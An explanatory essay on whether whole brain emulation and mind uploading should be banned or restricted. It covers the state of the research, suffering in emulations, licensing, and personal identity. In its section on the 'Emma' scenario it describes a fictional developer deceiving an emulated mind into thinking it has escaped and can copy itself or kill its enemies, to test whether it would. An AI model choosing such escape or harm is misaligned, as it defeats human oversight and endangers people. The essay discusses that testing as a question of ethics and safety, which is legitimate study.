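# Should whole brain emulation and mind uploading be prohibited or tightly restricted?

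## What brain emulation is, how far it has come, and what a restriction could cover

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for building a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. One use would be mind uploading, which means emulating a person's brain with the aim that the person lives on as the emulation. The idea has been in science fiction for decades. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. Neuroscientists have since mapped the wiring of an entire fly brain, but nobody has emulated a human brain or even a worm's.

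People already disagree about whether work on brain emulation should go ahead. Emulations might suffer or displace human minds, and uploading might kill the person who hoped to survive by it. A working emulation might also make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer, or more dangerous. Some people with worries want a ban, and others want a pause or licensing, while some people want the work to go faster. Choosing among these options is hard without knowing what counts as an emulation and how close anyone is to making one.

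### Emulation, simulation and imitation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes its central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain, so a chatbot that imitates a dead relative is not an emulation, however lifelike it seems.

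Most brain models in neuroscience fall short for a different reason. They have neurons but leave out much of what neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model that meets seven minimum requirements, including ones for the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and plasticity, the changes in neurons and their connections by which a brain learns and remembers. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Meeting the minimum requirements makes a model a candidate, and its faithfulness is measured separately. Maximilian Schons, who led that project, gives a similar list of necessary parts in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) and finds no existing model that has them all.

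### From living brain to running model

Researchers begin by recording neurons in a living animal, usually by engineering the cells to glow when active and filming them. Filming covers many cells, but at only about 1 to 30 frames a second, it is too slow to detect individual spikes (the electrical pulses by which most neurons signal). Electrodes record spikes to the millisecond, but from a few thousand neurons at most. The most complete recording so far covers about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent such recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future.

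The next step is destructive scanning, which records the brain's structure but kills the animal. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method swells the tissue up to twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections and dyes can mark particular molecules. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

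Finally, modellers write equations for each neuron, tune them to the recordings, and connect the resulting model to a real or simulated body. The table shows how far each step has come, with figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at single-neuron resolution | Wiring mapped | Notable running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half, for minutes at a time | About ten individuals | 136 neurons steering a simulated body in a zigzag crawl |
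| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, in both sexes | Every brain neuron, much simplified; reproduces feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, with 120,000 neurons | About 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny volumes, in clinical settings | About 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with largely guessed wiring |

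The human entry in the last column is less impressive than it sounds. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Computing power is also a poor guide to progress. A chip from the 1980s could have run a simple model of the worm's 300 neurons, but researchers still can't emulate the worm because they lack the data to set the equations correctly.

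Brain mapping is advancing fastest. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and imaging it another $200 million to $300 million. AI tracing tools have since cut the human labour about eightyfold, and Schons now thinks the whole map could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system and its links to the body, as The Transmitter reported in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

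### The fly that Eon did not upload

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom off dust and then eating, with simulated neurons flickering beside it. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

The company's engineers were more careful in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). They describe joining a published model of the fly's brain to a published model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons, activity spreads through the wiring, and the software reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Those readings steer controllers already trained to walk like a fly. The engineers chose some of the mappings between brain and body by hand, and they call the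 activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative". Plasticity, learning and hormonal change are "largely missing", so the virtual fly has almost no way to change in response to experience. By the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, it is a simulation that uses the wiring of a real fly's brain.

To examine how much the wiring contributes to behavior, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected the worm's connectome to the fly's body and trained the link between them by trial and error. The resulting fly walked, The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told the magazine that any random network might work as well. The Transmitter describes Eon's training as reinforcement learning, while Eon describes imitation of real flies, but the objection applies either way because a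 body already trained to walk makes almost any brain look competent. In *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, published in the newsletter Preserving Hope, Monash University neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston pointed out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

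This discredits the word "upload" but not the brain model, which Shiu and others had earlier checked against recordings from real flies. Some of the loudest complaints came from supporters of emulation. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to use the word without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests of success in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

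### How much detail is enough

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum gives a more basic reason for doubt. Emulation appeals to people because it seems to let them reproduce a mind by copying the brain's parts and their interactions, without having to understand the brain. But a connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that alter what neurons do, so copying the neurons and their wiring may not be enough. In the worm, these chemicals act on every neuron and every connection. A drug can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. The right level of detail is therefore unknown, and it may be below the neuron, perhaps far below. If a copy had to reproduce every molecule, Mandelbaum thinks it would be infeasible for a long time and possibly impossible for any computer.

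Mandelbaum discusses one live theory of consciousness, which he does not claim is true, in which feeling depends on the brain's specific biological machinery. If so, a copy of the wiring alone might feel nothing, and since wanting something seems to involve feeling, it might want nothing either. In that case it would be a powerful computer that nobody knew how to control.

Robin Hanson, an economist whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated workers, responded to Mandelbaum in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that emulating the brain in more detail would take more work and arrive later, but says everyone in the field has said so for decades. He also argues that an emulation by definition responds to the world as its original would, and that employers have always managed without knowing whether their staff's motives are real. A former student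 of Mandelbaum replied under the post that Hanson had not addressed Mandelbaum's argument, which is about a copy of the connectome only, and that such a copy would behave differently from the original.

The student is right about that, which resolves much of the disagreement. Hanson is describing an emulation that works, while Mandelbaum is asking whether a given kind of scan would produce one. There is some evidence on Mandelbaum's question. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because chemicals carried them outside the connections. Yet in the fly, a model combining the wiring with very crude simulated neurons was enough to identify the circuits for feeding and grooming. The claim that wiring is insufficient therefore looks well supported,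 but it does not follow that every molecule matters, and nobody has shown that.

Specialists' opinions vary widely. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, asked six of its researchers for their views in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Davy Deng takes the long failure to emulate the worm as proof that a wiring diagram holds too little information, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings from the whole behaving animal. Jeffrey Brown sees no agreement on what "good enough" means. Ila Fiete thinks the transfer of consciousness could be possible, while Alan Jasanoff currently finds it hard to imagine how. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a detailed simulation could be conscious but doesn't trust any existing way of measuring consciousness. Fiete also doubts that anyone can stop people from pursuing an idea once they have it,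 and puts more hope in guardrails.

### When it might arrive

The best evidence on expert opinion is *What are memories made of?*, a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025). The survey asked 28 questions between August and October 2024 and received 312 responses, 33 from researchers who publish on the physical basis of memory and 279 from people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of a human by 2075. The median respondent also gave a 40% chance that a perfectly preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memories, and a 62% chance if scientists had also recorded from that brain while the animal was alive.

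These numbers warrant caution because only 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second replied, and those who did were paid. On the related question of whether memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an answer near the median of 41%.

Schons is more optimistic. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or fish larva within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He puts an error of 20 to 50 years on the human date, and everything after the fly or fish depends on success there. His dates differ from the survey's partly because the targets differ. The survey question was about an emulation whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the original brain, whereas Schons expects the first human models to be generic, pieced together from many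 brains, with no particular person's memories. Such a model would be useless for mind uploading and would not meet the definition of whole brain emulation used here. A law written around uploading would therefore not cover it, even though it might be able to suffer and anyone could copy it.

### What a restriction could cover

A government could ban emulation permanently or impose a moratorium, which is a ban for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. It could also license the work, with rules for the welfare of whatever the work creates, or leave emulation to general law. The effect of each option depends on which activity it governs.

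- **Brain scanning** is the easiest activity to police, since it needs rare machines and years of work. It is also ordinary neuroscience. A ban on mapping dead tissue would stop research on brain disease along with emulation, so a sensible rule would be narrower, covering whole human brains, say, or destructive scanning of anyone still alive.
- **Animal emulation** is where the field plans to learn its trade. A fly-sized model runs on a gaming computer and the fly's connectome is public, so a licence would bind laboratories and companies but hardly hobbyists.
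- **Human emulation** would need a large data centre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide who work directly on emulation of any kind. A moratorium would be fairly enforceable and would cost little today. The difficulty is partial emulation, a model of some regions or functions, which medicine wants and which has no natural stopping point.
- **Copying** could have its own rule. A state might permit one emulation of a consenting person and forbid the second.
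- **Commercial use** is separable too. A state could license research and still forbid anyone to sell, lease or employ an emulation.

German embryo law shows that such mixtures can work but leave gaps. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics report *Neural organoids* (2026) explains that Germany makes it a crime to create embryos for research, yet allows scientists to use imported embryonic stem cells from lines that predate May 2007, after a federal institute has assessed each project. Stem cells made by reprogramming other cells fall outside both restrictions. A law on emulation would face the same trouble with definitions. Andregg has defended the fly by arguing that uploading comes in levels. A law that counted partial uploads would cover much of computational neuroscience, but no current work would fall under a law that required at least a minimal brain emulation.

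It is unclear whether any country has a law that names brain emulation. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) treats legal standards as still unwritten and calls for a minimum set of tests of how well an emulation matches its original. Such tests would protect the customers of an uploading service but would not settle whether the service should exist. General law covers some of the work that goes into emulation, such as experiments on live animals, but may well not cover the software. Britain's Human Tissue Act, for example, does not cover even living material grown from human cells outside the body, and software contains no cells.

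### Is it too early?

An obvious objection to any rule on brain emulation is that there is nothing yet to regulate. The Nuffield Council, a British bioethics body, largely accepted the same objection for neural organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. It concluded in May 2026 that legislation now would be "premature" because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. Early laws can impose limits out of proportion to the risk, and new research may make them outdated. But the Council also warned that waiting could leave scientists unsure what they may do, reduce public trust, and lead to a panicked law after the first scandal.

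The Council proposed preparing without legislating. Its recommendations include shared guidance that lists possible signs of sentience, a central record of projects, research into what limits the public would set, and government work on laws that it could bring in quickly. A sign of sentience would trigger closer ethical review but would not automatically stop the work. In July the British Neuroscience Association (2026) reported that attendees at a meeting had agreed to set up a cross-sector alliance, which the Council will coordinate, to write the guidance.

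Today's fly and worm models are a long way from a whole brain, and nobody knows which level of detail matters, so anyone drafting a statute now would have to guess. There is therefore a strong case that a permanent ban on human emulation would be premature.

It is weaker against the rest, because emulation differs from organoids in ways that favour acting sooner. An emulation is meant to resemble a brain, which organoids may never do. If a working emulation leaked, no later law could ensure that every copy was recalled, a problem that organoid tissue doesn't pose. Private companies also do part of the work, and they may have no established ethics review, as the Council notes of organoid research. Three measures would impose little burden and wouldn't depend on predictions about the 2040s: a register of projects, a legal definition of emulation, and a rule requiring a review before anyone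 goes beyond some milestone, such as a validated emulation of a mouse.

Enthusiasts are currently the ones drafting standards for brain emulation. Carboncopies is writing an ethics framework for emulation, partly because its members saw AI developers turn to ethics only after deployment. Eon Systems is writing its own standard for how faithful an upload must be.

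## Whether emulations could suffer, and whether that justifies a ban

The more closely an emulation matches a brain, the stronger the reason to think it could feel pain as that brain did. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports that philosophers generally treat the capacity for pain as enough for moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg worked out what this would require of researchers.

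Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, used to run computer models of neural networks. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he switched off his office computer one evening and realised he was deleting a network. He decided it was simpler than the bacteria he squashed by walking, but that a complex enough network might deserve care.

### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg expects people to go on disagreeing about whether software can suffer, and sees no easy way to prove it. He therefore proposes that researchers assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, if pinching a living mouse's tail would be cruel, a researcher shouldn't pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse, even without proof that the emulated mouse would feel it.

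This extends the ethics of animal research to software. In 1959 the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch set out three principles for experimenters: replace animals where possible, use fewer of them, and refine procedures so that they hurt less. Lawmakers have since written these principles into regulations, according to *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement*.

Under Sandberg's rule, an emulated mouse is only a partial replacement for a live one, because the emulation may also be able to suffer. Developing accurate emulations will probably require experiments on live animals too, as Sandberg said in a talk covered by io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

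Sandberg argued in a talk described in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Software offers ways to reduce pain that a living animal doesn't, and Sandberg suggests using virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain system altogether.

Leaving pain out of an emulation would solve only part of the problem. *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement* discusses a similar proposal to engineer laboratory animals that feel less pain, and lists what would still need considering: the animal's abilities, its use as a mere instrument, its flourishing and its death. An emulated mouse without pain would also be less useful scientifically. It would be a poorer copy, because pain affects how a mouse moves, rests and learns, and it would be useless for testing painkillers.

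Treating emulations like animals also copies the gaps in animal protection. Under European Union rules, switching from a protected species to an invertebrate can count as replacing animal use. Sandberg's rule would therefore restrict fly and worm emulations very little, and these are the only emulations near completion.

### Patients nobody can cure

Human emulations raise harder problems. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans may be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after. By his rule, if doctors may not switch off life support for a person in some condition, nobody may switch off an emulation in the same condition. He foresees a growing number of emulated "patients" who need a lot of computing resources, teach researchers nothing new and have no realistic hope of a cure.

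Unlike a hospital patient, an emulation can be stored until somebody learns how to repair it. Sandberg leaves open whether that would be acceptable. Storage seems better than the alternatives because it stops any suffering and destroys nothing, but without a plan for revival it is hard to distinguish from death.

Death is bad, Sandberg says, because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. But if technicians delete an emulation and restore it from yesterday's backup, it loses only a day of memories, which he calls a partial death. A human emulation might therefore volunteer for a painful, lethal experiment, knowing that a backup will take over. Current norms on self-experimentation would forbid this, though Sandberg notes that views on acceptable risk have changed before. The backup makes the death less bad, but it doesn't undo any pain the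 deleted copy felt.

Sandberg does not propose a ban on these grounds. His paper is about responsible policy for developing the field, and he thinks only a working human emulation can give good evidence of whether software suffers, because researchers could ask it. "We have to build these systems," he told Live Science. But a faithful emulation of a person would say "yes, I'm conscious" whether or not it was, because it reproduces what the original would say. Its answer would show that the copying had worked but give little evidence about whether it felt anything.

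### Metzinger's moratorium

For Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, the same ignorance is a reason to stop. Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at conscious experience in artificial systems, or knowingly risks it. His term for such experience is "synthetic phenomenology". The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody should risk adding to the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, because preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.
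2. There is no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to any hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk that machines will suffer.
3. The harm could be enormous and irreversible.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size.

Metzinger says the number of self-conscious machines might stay at zero for centuries or might far exceed the number of humans. He calls the danger a "suffering explosion" and thinks one already happened when evolution produced nervous systems. Companies might have a motive to cause another, because a machine that suffers from its failures and can't turn the suffering off might learn faster.

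Metzinger also gives four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a pain as its own. Some of its states must have negative value for it, so that it wants them to end. These states must also be "transparent", meaning that the system can't recognise them as representations produced by its own processing and so can't distance itself from them. He claims that blocking any one of these conditions prevents suffering, so designers might, for example, build a conscious system with no sense of self. He doesn't claim that the four together are enough for suffering.

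That option is of little use for brain emulation, because ordinary human brains meet all four conditions, and a faithful emulation would too if software can be conscious at all. An engineer who removed one of the conditions would no longer be making an emulation.

Metzinger never singles out brain emulation, but the ban covers it by implication. Bartlomiej Chomanski points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that arguments against creating artificial consciousness apply however someone creates it. A project to emulate a human brain would clearly fall under the ban, while brain mapping alone would not. Fly emulation is a borderline case because the ban uses the word "knowingly", so a scientist who is sure that software feels nothing could deny taking any known risk.

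Metzinger sets no test for ending the ban. He wants an open-ended, evidence-based process of risk assessment, which might lift the ban before 2050, extend it, or replace it with finer rules about which kinds of experience are acceptable. He admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering may be the first to create it. Studies of humans and animals could continue under the ban, so the assessment could continue too, though it might never establish whether software can suffer.

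The 2050 end date is a weakness. By the median estimates in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey of neuroscientists, the ban would lapse 15 years before the first emulated mouse and 75 years before the first emulated human. A moratorium on emulation would work better if it lasted until specified conditions were met.

### Do the premises hold?

One could object that only living organisms can suffer, and that a program that models pain contains no more pain than a weather model contains rain. If so, there is no risk of emulations suffering, and the scale and reversibility of that suffering don't matter. Metzinger's premise about the priority of suffering would still stand, but it wouldn't apply to software.

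The comparison with rain assumes what it needs to prove. A simulated storm is not wet, but a program that simulates a calculator really does add, and people disagree about whether pain is more like rain or more like addition. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites two surveys. In one, about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected or leaned against it. In the other, 67% of consciousness scientists thought that machines could be conscious and 12% thought they couldn't. These surveys don't settle the question, and neither is about emulations in particular. But the category objection defeats the case for precaution only if it is almost certainly right, and nobody has grounds to say that it is.

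The premise that the risk is incalculable is weaker for emulations than for other machines, because scientists can study pain in the animal or person being copied and look for the same activity in the copy. They could measure whether the copy's pain circuits were active, but would still have to guess whether activity in software hurts. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint that draws on experiments with genetically modified mice, therefore goes too far in arguing that emulation makes AI suffering measurable. The comparison also fails for badly damaged emulations, whose activity may not resemble that of any healthy brain, and early emulations are the most likely to be damaged.

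Emulations might replace laboratory animals and help researchers treat brain disease, so a ban could leave a great deal of suffering in place. This is a problem for Metzinger even if preventing suffering always comes first, because there could be suffering with or without a ban. His own premise also allows the risk where there are "very good reasons". He can reply that a delay postpones these benefits while a mistake could be permanent, and that animal researchers can already use partial models. The benefits therefore count against the ban only if they depend on a complete emulation, and few of those proposed today do.

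Whether the harm is irreversible depends on what people do with the emulation. A laboratory with a single emulation on its own machine can pause it at any time, although a very fast machine might run through years of pain before anybody noticed. The laboratory loses that control once copies leak or are sold. Irreversibility is therefore a clearer reason for strict limits on copying and commercial use than for a ban on every contained experiment.

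Together, the premises make a decent case for a moratorium on human emulation, because the possible victim is a person and little would be lost by pausing now. The case for stopping work on emulating worms and flies is poor unless one would also restrict experiments on real worms and flies.

### Emma

Sandberg and Metzinger worry mostly about suffering that researchers cause unintentionally, while Bradley and Saad describe harm that a developer would inflict deliberately to keep people safe. Bradley and Saad write about alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values, and use an emulation called Emma as their example.

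In the story, a company called OpenMind builds Emma around 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent at first because it starts as an average of many people. After trial-and-error corrections lasting the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in something like a dream or a psychosis. After about another million years, she can think clearly, and safety testing begins.

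OpenMind tricks Emma into believing that she has escaped and can copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. Automated software makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. Engineers put her through betrayal and bereavement to check whether her values hold up. This stage lasts about ten million years for her and just under two years for the engineers. OpenMind then tests groups of copies for about ten billion subjective years before releasing her for general sale.

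Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits and confines her, stunts her abilities, and gives her no political voice. There may be other wrongs that humans can't imagine, because her mind has become so unlike theirs.

Safety seems to require several of these. To find out how Emma behaves when she thinks nobody is watching, OpenMind has to deceive her. It could watch for brain states that indicate pain in humans, but for much of her training she is in states that no human brain has been in. It can't get her informed consent while deceiving her, or her advance consent to the process that forms her values. Giving her pleasure afterwards also does little to help. Bradley and Saad borrow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that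 having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't make it all right to punch her. A later Emma's happiness also doesn't compensate the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

OpenMind might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, they will create the race they fear.

They conclude that developers should delay such systems until these problems are solved. They don't claim that Emma's treatment is typical or that ethical alignment is impossible, and their argument doesn't require certainty that she is conscious. They think it is reasonable to put the probability that she has moral interests at 50% or higher, and unreasonable to put the probability that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%. Even at 1%, ten billion subjective years have the same expected weight as 100 million years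 of human experience.

The years are invented, and much of the horror comes from Emma's starting point. A faithful emulation of one adult would begin with that adult's memories and values and might need far less correction, though modellers would probably still produce some broken versions first. Emma copies no particular brain, so she isn't strictly a whole brain emulation. But that makes her more relevant to policy, because she resembles the generic models that Schons expects to come first.

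Bradley and Saad's argument is therefore strongest against building a human-like mind from averaged scans and training it for sale. A ban on commercial use would prevent the exploitation and mass production but not the testing, since even a non-profit laboratory would need to know whether Emma was dangerous. That is a reason to require a credible plan for humane testing before anyone runs such a model.

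### Protection and prevention without a ban

Chomanski argues that even if researchers learned to limit an emulation's suffering, its vulnerability would still be a moral problem. One party is extremely vulnerable to another when it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to refuse. Anyone with access to the computer could erase an emulation, alter its mind or secretly copy it. The emulation would have an adult's mind but be as dependent as a small child, perhaps for its whole existence.

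Chomanski argues that whether this makes creating emulations wrong depends on how other people will behave. He imagines that a man named Balthasar meets a genie, who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance at a decent life. The child will carry an implant that lets only Balthasar change its personality or kill it. It would be permissible for Balthasar to accept if everybody were reliably just, but not in a world of sadists, where institutions wouldn't help because sadists would run them. Real people are somewhere in between, so a lot depends on the institutions. Chomanski concludes that several competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central authority.

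This follows from his definition, since each provider has less power over someone who can turn to many independent ones. It would work for an emulation that knew its situation and could move to another host. But Emma knows only what OpenMind lets her know, and she can't leave. Competition between developers would, if anything, push them to spend less on her welfare. So some authority would first have to give emulations a right to leave, and be able to find any that people were hiding. The proposal also doesn't answer Metzinger, because it assumes that emulations won't suffer needlessly or undetectably, which he says nobody can yet ensure.

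Another option is to make such minds rarer without outlawing them. The blog post *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that prevention can succeed partially, as vaccines do, so it is not hopeless even if a ban is out of reach, as is commonly argued. Governments could tax AI systems according to how many markers of moral status they have, meaning features such as continual learning that may indicate a mind. They could make developers liable for mistreatment and require them to insure against it. Systems with more markers would need further evaluation, and then a licence, which could require developers to preserve the system's data, interview it about its welfare, and let it exit interactions.

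The post is about AI in general, and some of its argument doesn't apply well to emulation. Many AI developers could avoid the tax by leaving out a marker, but someone emulating a brain couldn't, because the aim is to resemble a brain. The tax would only make emulation more expensive. A ban on emulation is also less far-fetched than a ban on AI as a whole, because the field is tiny and no large industry depends on it.

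Licensing carries over much better. A licence for animal emulation could require pain relief and limit painful tests, as Sandberg suggests. A licence for human emulation, if a state ever allowed it, could also cap the number of copies and require the holder to set aside money to care for damaged ones. The obvious danger is that developers would cheat. Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is cheaper than preventing suffering, and the blog post has a similar warning about developers who hide markers from evaluators. Inspectors could at least compare an emulation with the original brain. If a mouse's pain circuits respond to a pinch and its emulation's do not, the developer should have to explain why.

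## Whether uploading preserves people or replaces them

Someone who pays for mind uploading wants to wake up as the emulation, not just to have an emulation that doesn't suffer. Even if the technology works, and the emulation is conscious and remembers the customer's childhood, it could still be a new person who mistakenly believes they are the customer.

The philosopher David Chalmers describes three procedures in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Destructive uploading destroys the brain in order to scan it, leaving the model as the person's only successor. In gradual uploading, tiny devices copy the behavior of neurons and replace them one at a time until none of the biological brain remains. Nondestructive uploading scans a living brain without harming it, so the original person survives alongside the copy. Only destructive uploading resembles anything laboratories can do now.

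### Dave and his copy

Chalmers sets out one argument against survival and one for it. In the first, a man called Dave is uploaded by a scan that leaves his brain intact. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave, who has Dave's body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. The natural view is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the same scan had destroyed the brain, DigiDave would be no different. So if he isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn him into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a sort of digital twin.

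One reply is that a person survives as whichever successor is closest to them, so DigiDave, the upload, is Dave only if BioDave, the biological original, is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on whether a technician in another room had destroyed BioDave's brain. Chalmers prefers to treat the case as a split, an idea he takes from Derek Parfit. BioDave and DigiDave can't both be identical to Dave, because they would then be identical to each other, but Dave might survive as both in every way that matters. Oxford's Practical Ethics blog compares uploading to an embryo dividing into twins. Neither twin is the original embryo, and there is no clear answer to whether the embryo survived.

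The argument for survival starts with a case in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. It seems absurd that any one month's surgery killed him. If the steps were made small enough, anyone who insisted that one of them did would have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. So Dave survives. The surgeons could also do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds, or, at the limit, replace the whole brain at once. Anyone who accepts that Dave survives the slow version but calls the instant version death has to explain why the speed matters.

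A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages matter. A ship is still the same ship after its owner replaces every plank over the years, but a ship built from its plans is a new one. Chalmers calls this the pessimist's best reply. He leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing it and would happily choose gradual uploading.

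The pessimist's reply is particularly strong against destructive scanning, the method likely to arrive first. In Chalmers's best case for gradual uploading, the brain stays active throughout, so one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end. Destructive scanning stops the brain, and a computer may start running the model decades later. A coma can also interrupt consciousness, but a person who wakes from one still has the same brain.

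### Minds, organisms and opinion polls

People disagree about these cases partly because they disagree about what a person is. On the psychological view, a person persists through continuity of memory, character and intention, so someone could survive as a good enough emulation. On the biological view, a person is a living organism, or at least needs a living brain, so slicing the brain kills them even if an emulation runs afterwards.

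The psychological and biological views each face a difficult case. If surgeons moved Dave's brain into another body, most people would expect Dave to go with it, although most of the organism stays behind. That supports the psychological view, or at least the view that a person goes where their brain goes. But Dave was once a foetus with no memories or character, and it is odd to say that the foetus was something else that Dave later replaced. The biological view avoids this problem because Dave and the foetus are the same organism. It also distinguishes Dave from any duplicate, since only BioDave is the organism that was there all along.

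| Who answered | What they judged | Survival | Death, or not revival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 philosophers, 2020 | Replacing a brain with a digital emulation | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| About 1,600 philosophers, 2020 | A teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| 22 brain-preservation practitioners, 2025 | Whole brain emulation as a way to revive someone | 73% | 23% | 5% |

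Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 23% completed it. A majority called uploading death, even though the psychological view was the most popular account of personal identity (44%, against 19% for the biological view). Fewer thought the teletransporter fatal, though it also destroys the original and makes a copy. The teletransporter's copy is flesh, so some of those who called uploading death probably doubted that software can be conscious, rather than that a copy can be the same person.

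The practitioners' answers come from *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), a survey sent to 46 people, of whom 22 responded. Many respondents have spent a decade or more in the field, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that such a group will be more optimistic than other scientists. Even so, five of the 22 at least leaned towards thinking that emulation would not revive anyone. Asking the emulations couldn't settle the matter because, as one respondent pointed out, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic.

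So nobody can honestly tell customers that they will survive. That uncertainty is a good reason to forbid destructive scanning for a healthy 30-year-old, who would risk about fifty years of life on a claim that most of the philosophers surveyed reject, but a poor reason to forbid it for someone with only a month to live.

### Nectome

Aurelia Song and Michael McCanna founded Nectome around 2016 to preserve people for later revival, possibly as emulations. The Oregon company already sells this preservation, which would be the first step toward uploading. Song also helped found Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly.

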